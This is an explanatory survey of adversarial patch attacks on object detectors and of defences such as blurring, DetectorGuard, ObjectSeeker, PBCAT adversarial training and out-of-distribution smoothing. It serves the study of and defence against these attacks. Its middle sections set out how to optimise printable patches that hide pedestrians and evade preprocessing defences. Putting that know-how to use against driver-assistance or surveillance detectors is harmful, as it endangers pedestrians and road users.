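# Adversarial patch attacks on object detectors and out-of-distribution smoothing as a defence

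## Object detectors and patch attacks

An object detector is a program, today almost always a neural network, that finds the objects in an image and returns a labelled box around each one. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians and road signs, and surveillance systems use them to find people. An adversarial patch is a printed or digital pattern whose colours an attacker has computed to make a detector make mistakes. For example, a detector can miss a person holding a patch in front of their chest, even though anyone looking at the footage can see them.

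Out-of-distribution smoothing is a defence against adversarial patches, based on the assumption that a working patch looks unlike anything in ordinary photographs. One component scores how unnatural each part of the image is, another replaces the parts that score too high, and the detector then runs on the repaired image. Its effectiveness depends a good deal on how detectors compute their boxes and on what an attacker can change.

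### What a detector returns

Given an image x, a detector returns a list of predictions, each with a bounding box (a rectangle with a position and a size), a class label such as "person" or "bus", and a confidence between 0 and 1. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, write this as f(x) = {(Bₙ, Yₙ, cₙ)}, where n indexes the predictions. The system discards predictions whose confidence falls below a threshold, typically around 0.5. Detectors also tend to put several overlapping boxes on the same object, so a step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and deletes the others that overlap it heavily.

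Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, works in two stages. First, a region proposal network slides over the image's features and evaluates candidate boxes of several sizes and shapes at every position, about 20,000 per image according to *DPatch* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2018). *A Study on Real-time Object Detection using Deep Learning* (2026) describes how this network gives each candidate an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object, and adjusts the box's coordinates. The second stage classifies the contents of the high-scoring candidates.

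YOLO has no separate proposal stage. In *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015), a single network predicts boxes and class probabilities from the whole image in one pass, at 45 images a second. YOLOv2, the version that Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé attacked in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras* (2019), reduces the image to a grid 32 times smaller in each dimension and predicts five boxes for each cell. A 416 × 416 pixel image therefore gives 13 × 13 cells and 845 boxes, each with a position, a size, an objectness score and one score per class.

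Both designs produce far more candidate boxes than there are objects and use scores to discard most of them. A patch can change which boxes are kept by lowering the scores of correct boxes or raising the scores of incorrect ones.

### How researchers score a detector

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with reference boxes, usually drawn by human annotators. Two boxes rarely match exactly, so researchers use intersection over union (IoU), which is the area where the boxes overlap divided by the area they cover together.

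Suppose the true box around a pedestrian is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector's box is the same size but sits 20 pixels too far to the right and 20 too low. The boxes overlap in 80 × 180 = 14,400 pixels and together cover 20,000 + 20,000 − 14,400 = 25,600 pixels, so the IoU is 14,400 / 25,600 ≈ 0.56. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, the prediction counts as correct. If the detector's box were another ten pixels right and down, the IoU would fall to 0.42, so the prediction would count as a false positive and the pedestrian as missed.

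Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. Raising the confidence threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, so a single pair of values describes performance at only one threshold. Average precision summarises performance across thresholds. To compute it, predictions are ranked from most to least confident, and precision is recorded each time recall rises down the list. Average precision is the area under the resulting curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision, or mAP, is the mean of that area over all classes.

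Take a test set with four pedestrians:

| Predictions, most confident first | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Four correct boxes | 1.00 |
| Three correct boxes, one pedestrian missed | 0.75 |
| Three correct boxes, then one false box | 0.75 |
| One false box, then three correct boxes | 0.48 |

In the last row, precision is 1/2 when the detector finds the first pedestrian, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third. Each find adds a quarter to recall, so average precision is ¼ × (1/2 + 2/3 + 3/4) = 0.48. Many benchmarks smooth the precision-recall curve before measuring the area under it, which would raise the figure to 0.56. A missed object always lowers recall, but a false box doesn't lower average precision if every correct box outranks it, even when its confidence is high enough to make a car brake. mAP is therefore a good measure of attacks that hide objects and a rather poor measure of attacks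 that create false detections.

The confidence threshold also affects the measured score. Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, scored the same unattacked YOLOv3 on the same images at 55.4 mAP when they counted every box above 0.001 confidence, and at 40.9 when they counted only boxes above 0.5. Comparing an attacked score at one threshold with a clean score at the other would greatly misstate the damage.

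### What the attacker may change

A patch attack replaces part of the image and leaves the rest alone:

x' = (1 − M) * x + M * p

Here x is the original image, p holds the patch's pixels, M is a mask that is 1 inside the patch region and 0 elsewhere, and the asterisk denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The formula replaces the region with p, whose pixels can be any valid colour, and leaves the rest of the image unchanged. In Lee and Kolter's main experiment, the patch was 80 to 120 pixels on each side and covered roughly 4 to 8 per cent of a 416 by 416 pixel image.

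The formula keeps its structure for a printed patch but needs a few additions. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) use a mask with soft edges and pass p through a model of the printer and a geometric warp that lays the patch on a vehicle's roof.

Much of the earlier research on adversarial examples studied an attacker who may alter every pixel, but only by a tiny amount ε, so that |x' − x| ≤ ε everywhere and a human sees no change. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017) pointed out that many systems run with no human checking each input, so an attacker has little reason to be subtle, and that defences built for small changes may fail against large local ones. Altering every pixel by a precise amount generally requires access to the image after the camera has taken it, whereas a patch can be a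 sheet of paper in the scene. The patch attacker's disadvantage is that all the tampering is in one place, where a defence can look for it.

Attackers pursue three goals. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object. A hallucination attack makes it report an object that is not there. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls these "appearing attacks". A misclassification attack leaves a box in place and changes its label.

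The definition of a successful attack is partly a matter of convention. In its real-world tests, *DisPatch* (2025) counts a hiding attack as successful if no predicted box has both a confidence above 0.9 and an IoU above 0.5 with the person's true box. This criterion favours the attacker, because a detector that still finds the person with 0.85 confidence counts as fooled, though most systems would act on that prediction.

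### How an attacker computes a patch

Training a network means adjusting its weights, step by step, so that a loss function (a number measuring how wrong the output is) goes down. A patch attack keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the patch's pixels so that the loss goes up. Backpropagation, the algorithm that trains the network, also supplies what the attacker needs here: for each pixel of the patch, the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The attacker pastes the patch into an image, runs the detector, computes this gradient, takes a small step, and starts again with another image. Lee and Kolter did this 300,000 times per patch. Their objective, with the symbols adapted to those above, is

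maximise over p: E[ J( h( A(p, x, t) ), y ) ]

where h is the detector, y the true boxes and labels, J the loss, and A the operation that transforms the patch by t and pastes it into image x. E is the average over images and transformations. Each step applies

p ← clip( p + α · sign(∇ₚJ) )

with α as the step size. The clipping forces every colour back into the range from 0 to 1, which turns out to matter. Because one p has to serve for all images, the result is universal: the attacker can print it once and use it in scenes that never appeared in the optimisation.

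The procedure requires the model's weights, which makes it a white-box attack. An attacker without them can optimise the patch against their own detector and hope that it transfers to the target. An attacker who knows that a defence processes images before the detector does can include that defence in the optimisation, in what is called an adaptive attack.

Averaging over t helps a patch optimised on a computer work in the physical world. Athalye and colleagues introduced the technique as Expectation over Transformation in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017), because earlier adversarial examples stopped working once the angle or viewpoint changed. A pattern computed for a single view can depend on an exact arrangement of pixels, which a camera slightly to the left will not reproduce. If the attacker draws a new rotation, size and brightness at every optimisation step, gradients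 that help in only one view tend to cancel out over many steps, while features that work across views accumulate. Lee and Kolter tilted the patch by up to 5 degrees, rotated it in the image plane by up to 10 degrees, scaled its brightness by a factor between 0.4 and 1.6, and placed it anywhere in the image.

Later measurements support this account and show which transformations matter most. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, rebuilt real scenes as three-dimensional models, attached patches to objects and rendered the scenes from many viewpoints. Patches computed without any transformations had almost no effect away from the original view. Training with geometric transformations alone provided most of the benefit across viewing angles, while patches trained only against blur, noise and compression had close to zero effect. The comparison used image classifiers, not detectors, but the geometry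 of a flat patch seen from the side is the same for both.

Attackers who mean to print usually add further terms to the loss. Thys and colleagues minimised

L = α·L_nps + β·L_tv + L_obj

in which L_obj is the highest objectness score in the image. L_nps, the non-printability score, adds up how far each patch pixel lies from the nearest colour a printer can produce. L_tv, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so favours smooth patches over grainy ones. Other attackers constrain the patch to resemble an ordinary picture or the print on a garment.

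### From classifiers to detectors, 2017 to 2019

Brown and colleagues made their patch in 2017 for image classifiers, networks that give a whole picture one label. The classifier VGG16 labelled their photograph of a banana on a table "banana" with 97 per cent confidence. When they put a printed sticker of the patch beside the banana, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99 per cent confidence. They reasoned that a classifier has to pick one label, so it learns to detect the most salient item, and the sticker was more salient than any real object. They expected detectors to be more robust because a detector could label the patch a toaster without changing its labels for the rest of the scene.

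Liu and colleagues confirmed the second half of that prediction in 2018. Faster R-CNN still detected every object in their example image after they added the toaster patch, which they attributed to the thousands of regions a patch would have to influence at once. Their own attack, DPatch, targeted the bounding boxes and class labels together. It was a 40-by-40-pixel square in the top left corner, optimised so that the detector would treat it as the only object in the image, and it suppressed detection across the whole image. On the Pascal VOC 2007 test set, Faster R-CNN fell from 75.1 mAP to 2.9 with a patch that had no target class and to 0.98 with one that targeted the television class. They report that YOLO fell from 65.7 to zero, but their per-class scores average about 3.4, so a fall to a few points is the safer reading.

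Lee and Kolter found a flaw in this the following year. The DPatch procedure never clipped its colours, so the finished patches could contain values that no valid image can hold. They repeated the attack on YOLOv3 with clipping and random placement, counting every box above 0.001 confidence. DPatch lowered the detector's mAP only from 55.4 to 39.6, whereas their own method lowered it to 13.8. They suspect that DPatch did worse because of its objective, which the optimiser can satisfy by making the detector recognise the patch, even if the other objects are still detected. Their method instead maximises the loss on the true boxes, which is lower when those objects are still detected.

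Later papers call their version Robust DPatch. They also printed a patch on ordinary paper and held it up to a webcam running YOLOv3, where it suppressed detections of objects it did not touch. It had less effect on distant objects and failed on those detected with the highest confidence. They give no success rate for this test. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) reports that the original DPatch, trained digitally and applied in a physical scene, lowered YOLOv3's average confidence only from 0.96 to 0.88.

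Also in 2019, Thys and colleagues attacked person detection. Earlier physical attacks on detectors had concentrated on stop signs, which all look alike, while people vary in clothing, pose and build. The team computed a patch about 40 centimetres square, to be held in front of the body, and compared three objectives on YOLOv2. Minimising the "person" score left recall at 77.6 per cent, and the detector tended to assign the person to another class. Minimising the product of the class and objectness scores reduced recall to 39.3 per cent, and one of the resulting patches looked like a teddy bear, and the detector classified it as one. Minimising objectness alone reduced recall the most, to 26.5 per cent.

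Recall without a patch was 100 per cent by construction in that experiment, because the researchers used the detector's own boxes as the ground truth. A patch of random noise is a better baseline, and it left recall at 87.1 per cent. Covering part of a person therefore lowers recall somewhat by itself, but most of the drop came from the computed pattern. The printed version hid people in video footage when they held it in the right position, but the paper again reports no rates. The patch transferred poorly to Faster R-CNN.

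### Printed patches in recent tests

Patches have since become better at transferring to detectors they were not optimised against. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimised one patch jointly against YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, then tested it on SSD, which was not used in the optimisation. On the COCO dataset, with digital patches and an IoU threshold of 0.45, SSD scored 56.9 mAP with a plain grey patch and 32.1 with the optimised one.

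*Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (August 2025) reports a physical test of a patch printed on A4 paper and fixed to a pedestrian's chest. The researchers filmed the pedestrian with a phone from inside an approaching car. The detector found the pedestrian with confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but missed the pedestrian entirely when it carried the patch. This comparison makes the result fairly convincing because it rules out the paper itself as the cause. However, the test was small, and the researchers concede that they could not fully control the conditions.

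How often a printed patch works depends heavily on the camera's position. Yuan and Zhang photographed printed patches on seven objects, including a stop sign and a laptop. An image classifier gave the attacker's chosen label 45 per cent of the time overall. Within one metre, the rate was 63 per cent nearly head-on and 0.2 per cent beyond 45 degrees, though between one and three metres the wide angles gave 67 per cent. Beyond three metres, it was 20 to 25 per cent. Yuan and Zhang tested two newer detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, on rendered scenes instead. The patches hid objects from some viewpoints and lost much of their effect as the camera moved away from the view they were computed for.

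The threat looks weaker still for detectors that work on aerial images. Shrestha and colleagues printed decals for vehicle roofs and found no detectable effect in a physical test, but the test was small, and its upper bound of 13.3 per cent does not exclude the 12.1 per cent that their simulation had predicted. Even in simulation, no detector lost more than 2.6 percentage points beyond what it lost to a control patch of the same size. Two earlier studies of overhead detection that they cite also found printed patches much less effective than digital ones, though another reported that the attack carried over to the physical world.

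They also observe that most published evidence on such attacks from the air is digital, with the patch pasted into the image file. This can overstate how well an attack works. For close, oblique views, the usual method of warping the patch and pasting it onto the image predicted a 60 per cent success rate, but Yuan and Zhang's printed patches succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time.

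## Why patches are hard to defend against in object detection

Most early defences against adversarial examples target faint noise across the whole image, and most of those protect classifiers. A patch attack on a detector differs in both respects, so these defences rarely work against it.

### Patch pixels can take any colour

Blurring removes much of the faint noise used in some adversarial attacks, but it can be less effective against patches. A common limit in research on faint noise is ε = 4/255, which lets the attacker change each colour value by at most 4 on a scale from 0 to 255. Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, so small changes that vary from one pixel to the next tend to cancel out, while larger shapes such as the outline of a car survive. JPEG compression has a similar effect because it stores fine detail coarsely. In a patch, the attacker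 can change colour values by any amount, so the patch can consist of large, high-contrast shapes that survive blurring about as well as the car does.

Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) tested blurring as a defence for YOLOv2 in *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*. Their patches lowered its mAP from 76.9 to 56.2. Blurring the patched images with a 7 × 7 pixel filter raised it to 71.5, recovering about three quarters of the loss. But the blur only worked against an attacker who didn't expect it. When the researchers computed new patches with the blur included at randomly chosen steps of the optimisation, mAP fell to 53.3.

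### The defender does not know the patch's position, size, shape or number

A defender who knew that the patch was a square of 32 × 32 pixels could cover each possible position in turn and run the detector on each masked copy. At least one copy would contain no trace of the patch, but a 416 × 416 image has 385 × 385 = 148,225 positions to cover. Larger masks at wider spacing would reduce the number but hide more of the scene. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022) point out in *ObjectSeeker* that listing the positions no longer works if the patch's size and shape are unknown. A second patch makes the search harder still, because the defender has to cover pairs of positions.

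Small objects limit what any defence can achieve. A 32 × 32 patch takes up only 0.6 per cent of the image, but *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) reports that 15.2 per cent of the objects in Pascal VOC and 44.5 per cent of those in COCO are smaller than the patch. The patch can completely cover one of these objects, and removing it from a single image will not recover the object underneath.

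### A patch can act on objects it does not touch

In detectors such as YOLO and Faster R-CNN, each prediction depends on an area around the object called the receptive field, which in a deep network can span the entire image. This improves accuracy because the surroundings help identify the object. For example, a blurry shape on a road is more likely to be a car than a boat. But it also lets an attacker change the prediction for an object by placing a patch elsewhere in the image.

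Saha and colleagues put a 100 × 100 pixel patch in the top left corner of each image, covering less than 6 per cent of its area. They computed one patch for each object class to make the detector miss that class, and tested it only on images where no object of that class overlapped the patch. The attack lowered mAP from 76.9 to 56.2. They excluded false detections at the patch from the score, so the fall mostly reflects real objects the detector missed. Average precision for aeroplanes dropped from 79.3 to 29.7, while dining tables barely changed. In a related test with a separate patch for each image, a white square or random noise in the same corner had no effect, so the computed pattern was responsible. The attack, which was digital in all these tests, also worked on road scenes from the KITTI dataset, where average precision for cars fell from 59.0 to 31.8.

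The obvious remedy is to stop the detector from using an object's surroundings. Replacing the filters in YOLOv2's later layers with ones that cover a single position made the patch ineffective, but it also lowered mAP on clean images to 59.6, a drop nearly as large as the one the attack had caused. A training penalty that discourages each prediction from depending on features outside its own box worked better. Clean mAP stayed at 76.1 and mAP under attack rose to 64.8, though more than half of the drop caused by the attack remained.

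Context effects also make a patch harder to find. A defender cannot just inspect the area around each detection, because the patch may be elsewhere in the image, and an object the detector missed has no box to inspect.

### Why a classifier's defence does not carry over

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can succeed on a given input. For classifiers, these proofs often work by counting votes. Suppose a system divides an image into 100 regions and each region votes for a label. If the patch can touch at most 10 regions, the attacker can move at most 10 votes from the leading label to the runner-up, which cuts the lead by up to 20. A lead of more than 20 votes is therefore safe, whatever the patch looks like. The defender can also collect votes from copies of the image with different parts masked, since the patch can only affect copies where part of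 it is visible.

Taking a majority vote across masked copies of an image doesn't work for a detector's output. Given two masked copies of a street scene with a motorbike and a pedestrian, a detector might return only a box around the front half of the motorbike in the first copy. In the second, it might box the rear half, label it a bicycle and also find the pedestrian, whom the mask hid in the first. The two lists of detections differ in length, coordinates and labels even though nobody has attacked the image. Disagreement between copies is therefore poor evidence of a patch, and there is no single answer for a majority to agree on.

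Detectors are also hard to defend because they make many decisions per image. Each object needs its own proof, whereas a classifier needs a proof for only one label. Certified classifiers make many mistakes even on clean images. Xiang and Mittal noted in 2021 that the best one available lost more than 20 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet, a standard classification benchmark. Their own system applies a classifier to overlapping windows of the image. A 48 × 48 grid of features contains 41 × 41 = 1,681 windows of size 8 × 8. If the classifier mistook background for an object in 1 per cent of windows, there would be false detections in about 17 windows per image.

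### DetectorGuard: an ordinary detector with a certified check

Xiang and Mittal describe DetectorGuard as the first provable defence against patches that hide objects from a detector. It uses the robust classifier only to check an ordinary detector. The detector produces its boxes as usual, while a second network estimates where the image contains an object of any kind.

Each feature in this second network depends on only 33 × 33 pixels, and neighbouring features are 8 pixels apart. A patch 32 pixels wide can therefore affect at most (32 + 33 − 1) / 8 = 8 features along each dimension, or 64 of the 2,304 in the grid. The system sets negative class scores to zero, adds up the scores in each window and produces a map that marks each location as object or not, regardless of class.

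The system then compares this map with the detector's boxes:

- If a box covers a marked area, the two agree, and the system keeps the box.
- If the detector reports a box where the map is empty, the system trusts the detector. Objects that the robust classifier overlooks therefore do no harm on clean images.
- If a cluster of marked locations remains with no box over it, the system raises an alert and returns no boxes at all.

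The proof considers the worst an attacker can do to the map. Scores cannot go below zero, so the most effective way to erase an object is to push every score the patch touches to zero. For each possible patch position, Xiang and Mittal set those scores to zero and check whether the remaining scores inside the object's true box still form a cluster. If they do at every position, no patch of that size can remove the object from the map. An attacker who hides the object from the detector will then trigger the alert, even if they know exactly how the system works.

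The guarantee covers only hiding attacks that use one patch, and only objects that the detector finds in the clean image. The defence counts as successful if it raises an alert or outputs a box that covers even part of the object, whatever the box's label. An attacker could still try to interrupt the system by triggering alerts. Xiang and Mittal suggest that a car could hand control back to the driver after an alert, which requires a driver who is ready to take over.

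The check has little effect on clean images. With YOLOv4 on Pascal VOC, it lowered average precision from 92.9 to 92.4 and raised false alerts on 4.0 per cent of clean images. However, certified recall, the share of objects with a proof, was low. For a 32 × 32 patch, it was 24.6 per cent when the patch was far from the object, 18.6 per cent when it was close, and 7.5 per cent when it could lie on the object. On COCO, the figures were 10.1, 6.5 and 1.9 per cent.

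A better detector would have helped little, because the weak point was the robust classifier. When the researchers simulated a detector that makes no mistakes on clean images, certified recall for distant patches on VOC rose only to 28.6 per cent. Certified recall was much higher for large objects than for small ones. For about 60 per cent of dogs, detection was provably robust to a patch placed close to them.

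### ObjectSeeker: hiding half the image at a time

ObjectSeeker, from the same group a year later, needs no robust classifier and raises no alerts. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the image, masks each side of each line in turn, and runs an ordinary detector on the 120 resulting images. If a line doesn't cross the patch, one of its two masks covers the patch completely. This works for a patch of any shape or position, provided that some line misses it and leaves enough of the object visible on the side without the patch.

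The detector also runs on the original image, so most objects have many overlapping boxes. ObjectSeeker removes a box from a masked image if a box from the original image covers more than 60 per cent of it. It then groups the remaining boxes and merges each group into one large box. During a hiding attack, the original image has no box for the hidden object, so ObjectSeeker keeps the object's boxes from the masked images and the object reappears in the output.

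An attacker who knows this could try to make the detector produce a false box on the original image, in order to remove a correct box from a masked one. The proof shows why this needn't succeed. Let A be the area of the correct box, B the part of A that lies outside the object's true box, and G the area of the true box. Any box that removes the correct one has to cover more than 0.6 × A of it. At most B of that can lie outside the object, so the false box must cover more than

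(0.6 × A − B) / G

of the object itself. Take a pedestrian whose true box measures 100 × 200 pixels, so that G = 20,000. Suppose a mask hides the patch and the pedestrian's legs, and the detector finds the upper body with a box of 12,000 pixels, 1,000 of them outside the true box. A box that removes this one must cover more than (7,200 − 1,000) / 20,000 = 31 per cent of the pedestrian. Either the correct box survives or the attacker's own box marks the pedestrian. To certify an object, Xiang and colleagues look for such a box at every possible patch position.

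They compared the two systems on the YOLOR detector, with a square patch covering 1 per cent of the image. The last three columns give certified recall in per cent, at settings where the detectors find 80 per cent of objects in clean VOC images and 60 per cent in clean COCO images.

| Dataset and defence | Clean average precision | Patch far from object | Patch close to object | Patch on object |
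|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, none | 94.3 | – | – | – |
| VOC, DetectorGuard | 93.0 | 32.7 | 25.1 | 12.0 |
| VOC, ObjectSeeker | 92.9 | 58.9 | 46.7 | 18.0 |
| COCO, none | 70.3 | – | – | – |
| COCO, DetectorGuard | 69.6 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.0 |
| COCO, ObjectSeeker | 69.3 | 41.5 | 28.8 | 15.5 |

ObjectSeeker's lead over DetectorGuard is larger than it appears in the table, because its figures are for a version that also certifies the class label, which DetectorGuard doesn't do. ObjectSeeker also defends fairly well against context attacks, since its certified recall for patches off the object barely changed as the patch grew from 1 to 10 per cent of the image.

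The last column matters most if the attacker can put the patch anywhere, because Xiang and colleagues found that certified recall against all positions was identical to certified recall against patches on the object. By that measure, more than four fifths of the objects in either dataset have no proof that they will be detected under attack, so an attack on them may or may not succeed. Certified recall also falls as the patch grows, and the patches that Lee and Kolter used in 2019 covered 4 to 8 per cent of the image.

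These figures also use a generous definition of detection. By default, a box needs only the correct label and some overlap with the object. A box around the entire image would qualify, although it would be of little use to a car steering around a pedestrian. When the researchers required the box to cover a larger share of the object, certified recall for patches on the object dropped sharply, while the other two columns changed little until the required share was large.

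The defence also takes a lot of computation, since each image needs 121 detector runs. The researchers reached 25 images a second on VOC with eight graphics processors and further optimisations. For two patches, they masked with every pair of the original masks, so the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of masks. In a test on 200 images with two patches of half the size, certified recall was 51.7 per cent for distant patches and 5.1 per cent for patches on the object.

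*PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that certified methods still have two limits: they work only against very small perturbations, and they are slow to run. The paper compares its defence mainly with uncertified methods.

### Adversarial training and its cost

Adversarial training changes the detector itself, by showing it attacked images during training together with the correct boxes. With the loss J and detector h from the previous section, and θ for the detector's weights, the goal is

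minimise over θ: E[ max over δ: J( h(x + δ), y ) ]

where δ is the change that the attack makes to the image. The inner maximisation is an attack on the current weights, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights to withstand it. Because the weights keep changing, the attack has to be computed again and again.

Saha and colleagues tested adversarial training as a baseline in 2019. Training on patches computed in 30 steps lowered clean mAP to 70.5, and mAP under attack was 50.5, worse than the undefended detector's 56.2. Training on patches computed in 2,000 steps took almost six days and did even more harm.

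Making the patches is itself slow. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) needed 49.4 hours on one graphics processor to compute a single conventional patch against a YOLOv5 model. They argue that a detector trained on a few such patches will have blind spots, because the optimisation tends to produce similar patterns. Their method works on small random subsets of the images and continues from one patch to the next, which gave 25 patches in 112.6 hours. These patches were somewhat weaker, with an average success rate of 60.0 per cent, compared with 66.9 per cent for the conventional one.

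Choosing where to put the patches adds further computation. Training on a patch in a harmless position does little to improve the detector, so methods made for classifiers search for a damaging one. One such method tries t positions at each of k steps. Li and colleagues calculated that in detection this would take k × (1 + t) passes through the network for each object, or n × k × (1 + t) for an image with n objects. With ten objects, ten steps and four candidate positions, one update of the weights would take 500 passes.

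PBCAT places a square patch at a random position within an object's box, usually near the centre. If the position were fixed, the patch would reveal where the box is, and the detector could learn to locate objects by their patches. PBCAT then divides the square into an 8 × 8 grid, measures the average size of the loss gradient in each cell, and keeps the half of the cells with the largest gradients, where changing the pixels affects the loss most. This replaces the search over positions with a selection within one square, using a gradient that the training step needs anyway.

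The method saves more time by using each backward pass twice, to update both the attack and the detector's weights. It also adds faint noise of up to 4/255 over the whole image, because some attacks, such as clothing with an adversarial pattern all over it, cover far more than a small square. When the researchers enlarged the training patches instead, the detector learned poorly, perhaps because the patches destroyed too much of the object.

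The detector was a Faster R-CNN trained on COCO and tested on finding people, against attackers with full knowledge of the defended model. The table gives average precision for the attack by Thys and colleagues and for two kinds of adversarial clothing, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, both rendered on a three-dimensional figure. AdvCaT resembles ordinary camouflage.

| Training | No attack | Patch by Thys and colleagues | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
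|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The gains are large, and accuracy without an attack drops by less than a point. None of the ten defences without adversarial training scored above 64.4 against the patch or above 6.0 against either kind of clothing.

Much of the improvement came, unexpectedly, from adding faint noise to the training. A detector trained on patches alone scored 35.4 against the patch attack, slightly below the undefended one. Adding the noise raised the score to 72.8, and selecting cells by gradient raised it to 77.6. Saha and colleagues had doubted that defences made for faint noise would suit patches, since a patched image's pixel values can differ greatly from the original's. They were right about blurring, but training against faint noise evidently helps against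 patches too.

The results depend a good deal on the settings and the detector. Keeping 70 per cent of the cells instead of half lowered the score against AdvTexture from 60.2 to 19.0. These comparisons used the same attacks as the main results, so the chosen settings may suit those attacks better than others. On FCOS, a single-stage detector, PBCAT scored 58.0 against the patch, compared with 53.9 for ordinary training. Its gain against AdvTexture was much larger, at 55.1 compared with zero for ordinary training. On DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT raised the patch score from 2.4 to 56.3 but reached only 16.8 against AdvTexture.

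Performance across all 80 COCO classes was weaker. With a small patch on every object, average precision was 37.8, compared with 18.4 for ordinary training. These tests also put the pattern on the target itself, so they don't show how the detector would handle a patch in the corner of the image. In a physical test, the researchers ran the detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothing. It found them in most frames, but the paper doesn't report a detection rate.

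Adversarial training doesn't increase a detector's running time, but it offers no proof of robustness, and each detector must be trained separately. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, even starting from a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) that had already undergone adversarial training. No such backbone was available for the YOLO models, so Li and colleagues left them out.

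Finding and removing the patch would avoid many of these drawbacks. The detector wouldn't need retraining, the number of runs wouldn't have to grow with the number of possible positions, and a large patch might be easier to find than a small one. But an attacker can also optimise the patch to evade the finder. Saha and colleagues trained a network that recognised 98.3 per cent of their patched images. When they included this network in the optimisation, it recognised 5.5 per cent of the newly patched images, and the new patches were almost as damaging to the detector as the old ones.

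## Out-of-distribution smoothing as a framework

Unlike blurring and JPEG compression, which process every part of an image in the same way, out-of-distribution smoothing changes only the parts that look unnatural. In principle, it can therefore alter a patch drastically while doing little harm to the scene around it.

*Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing* (Feng, Jha and Prakash, 2022) started from an ideal version of such a defence. A rewritten version, published in December 2024, describes a more practical framework with two components.

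### The ideal preprocessor

A preprocessor is a function f that changes an image before the detector receives it. The ideal one moves any input to the nearest in-distribution image, meaning the nearest image that could have come from the kind of data the detector was built for. Feng and colleagues write this as an optimisation problem:

minimise over f: E[ v( f(x + δ) − (x + δ) ) ]

subject to c( f(x) ) = 0

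The symbols have these meanings:

- x is a natural image, drawn from the data distribution D.
- δ is the attacker's change to the image, drawn from a set S of permitted changes. For a patch, δ = M * (p − x), which makes x + δ the patched image from the first section.
- v measures the size of a difference between two images.
- c tests whether an image is natural. It equals 0 if the image is in-distribution and differs from 0 otherwise.
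- E is the average over natural images and permitted changes.

The preprocessor should change its input as little as possible while returning a natural image. At run time, the preprocessor receives only the sum x + δ and cannot separate x from δ.

The constraint as printed applies only to f(x), the output for an unattacked image, which makes the problem trivial. A function that returns every input unchanged has a distance of zero and satisfies the constraint because x is already natural, but it leaves every patch in place. The paper's stated aim is a function for both natural and adversarial inputs, so the constraint has to include c( f(x + δ) ) = 0 as well.

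With that addition, the solution replaces each input with the natural image closest to it. An image that is already natural stays unchanged, so the defence doesn't reduce accuracy on clean images. The solution chooses from all images that pass the test c, including ones no camera has taken, rather than only from the training set, where the most similar picture would usually show a different street.

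The closest natural image is not necessarily the one the attacker started from. Suppose someone in a plain grey jacket holds a colourful patch in front of their chest. If v adds up the changes in pixel values, restoring the grey jacket gives a large v, because nearly every patch pixel has to change a lot. Turning the patch into an ordinary printed T-shirt in similar colours gives a smaller v. The result would still be useful, as long as the detector recognises people in printed T-shirts.

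Feng and colleagues suggest that an exact description of natural images might completely solve the problem of adversarial examples. This seems too optimistic, because detectors also miss objects in ordinary photographs, and an attacker could try to steer the preprocessor towards producing an image in which the detector makes this mistake.

Nobody has an exact c, and it isn't clear which v to use. The 2022 paper instead uses three rules about texture and colour to describe ways in which patches differ from natural images. An attack that breaks none of the rules gets through. The researchers hope to add more rules over time, each of which would restrict the attacker further, as long as it rarely affects natural pixels. They contrast this with JPEG compression and blurring, which don't combine well into a stronger defence.

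### An oracle and a smoother

The December 2024 version, by Feng, Mangaokar and colleagues, has a new title, *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing*. Its framework, OODSmoother, divides the preprocessor into two components. An OOD oracle scores each feature of an image by how far it is from natural content, and an OOD smoother removes the high-scoring features. A feature can be a single pixel or a larger region. The oracle can be wrong, although in computer science the term usually means a component that always gives the right answer.

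The framework also describes defences that other groups had already published, including *Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2022) and *PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023). Both use a patch segmenter, a neural network that labels each pixel as patch or not patch.

| Defence | OOD oracle | OOD smoother |
|---|---|---|
| *Segment and Complete* | A segmenter produces a first mask, and a second step extends it to a complete patch shape | Removes everything under the mask |
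| *PatchZero* | A segmenter labels each pixel | Repaints the patch with mean pixel values |

Both smoothers use content that is unlikely to affect the detector, without trying to produce a natural image. They drop the constraint in the ideal problem, since a flat rectangle in the middle of a street would fail any reasonable test c. Many networks subtract the mean colour from their input, so a region painted in that colour becomes zeros.

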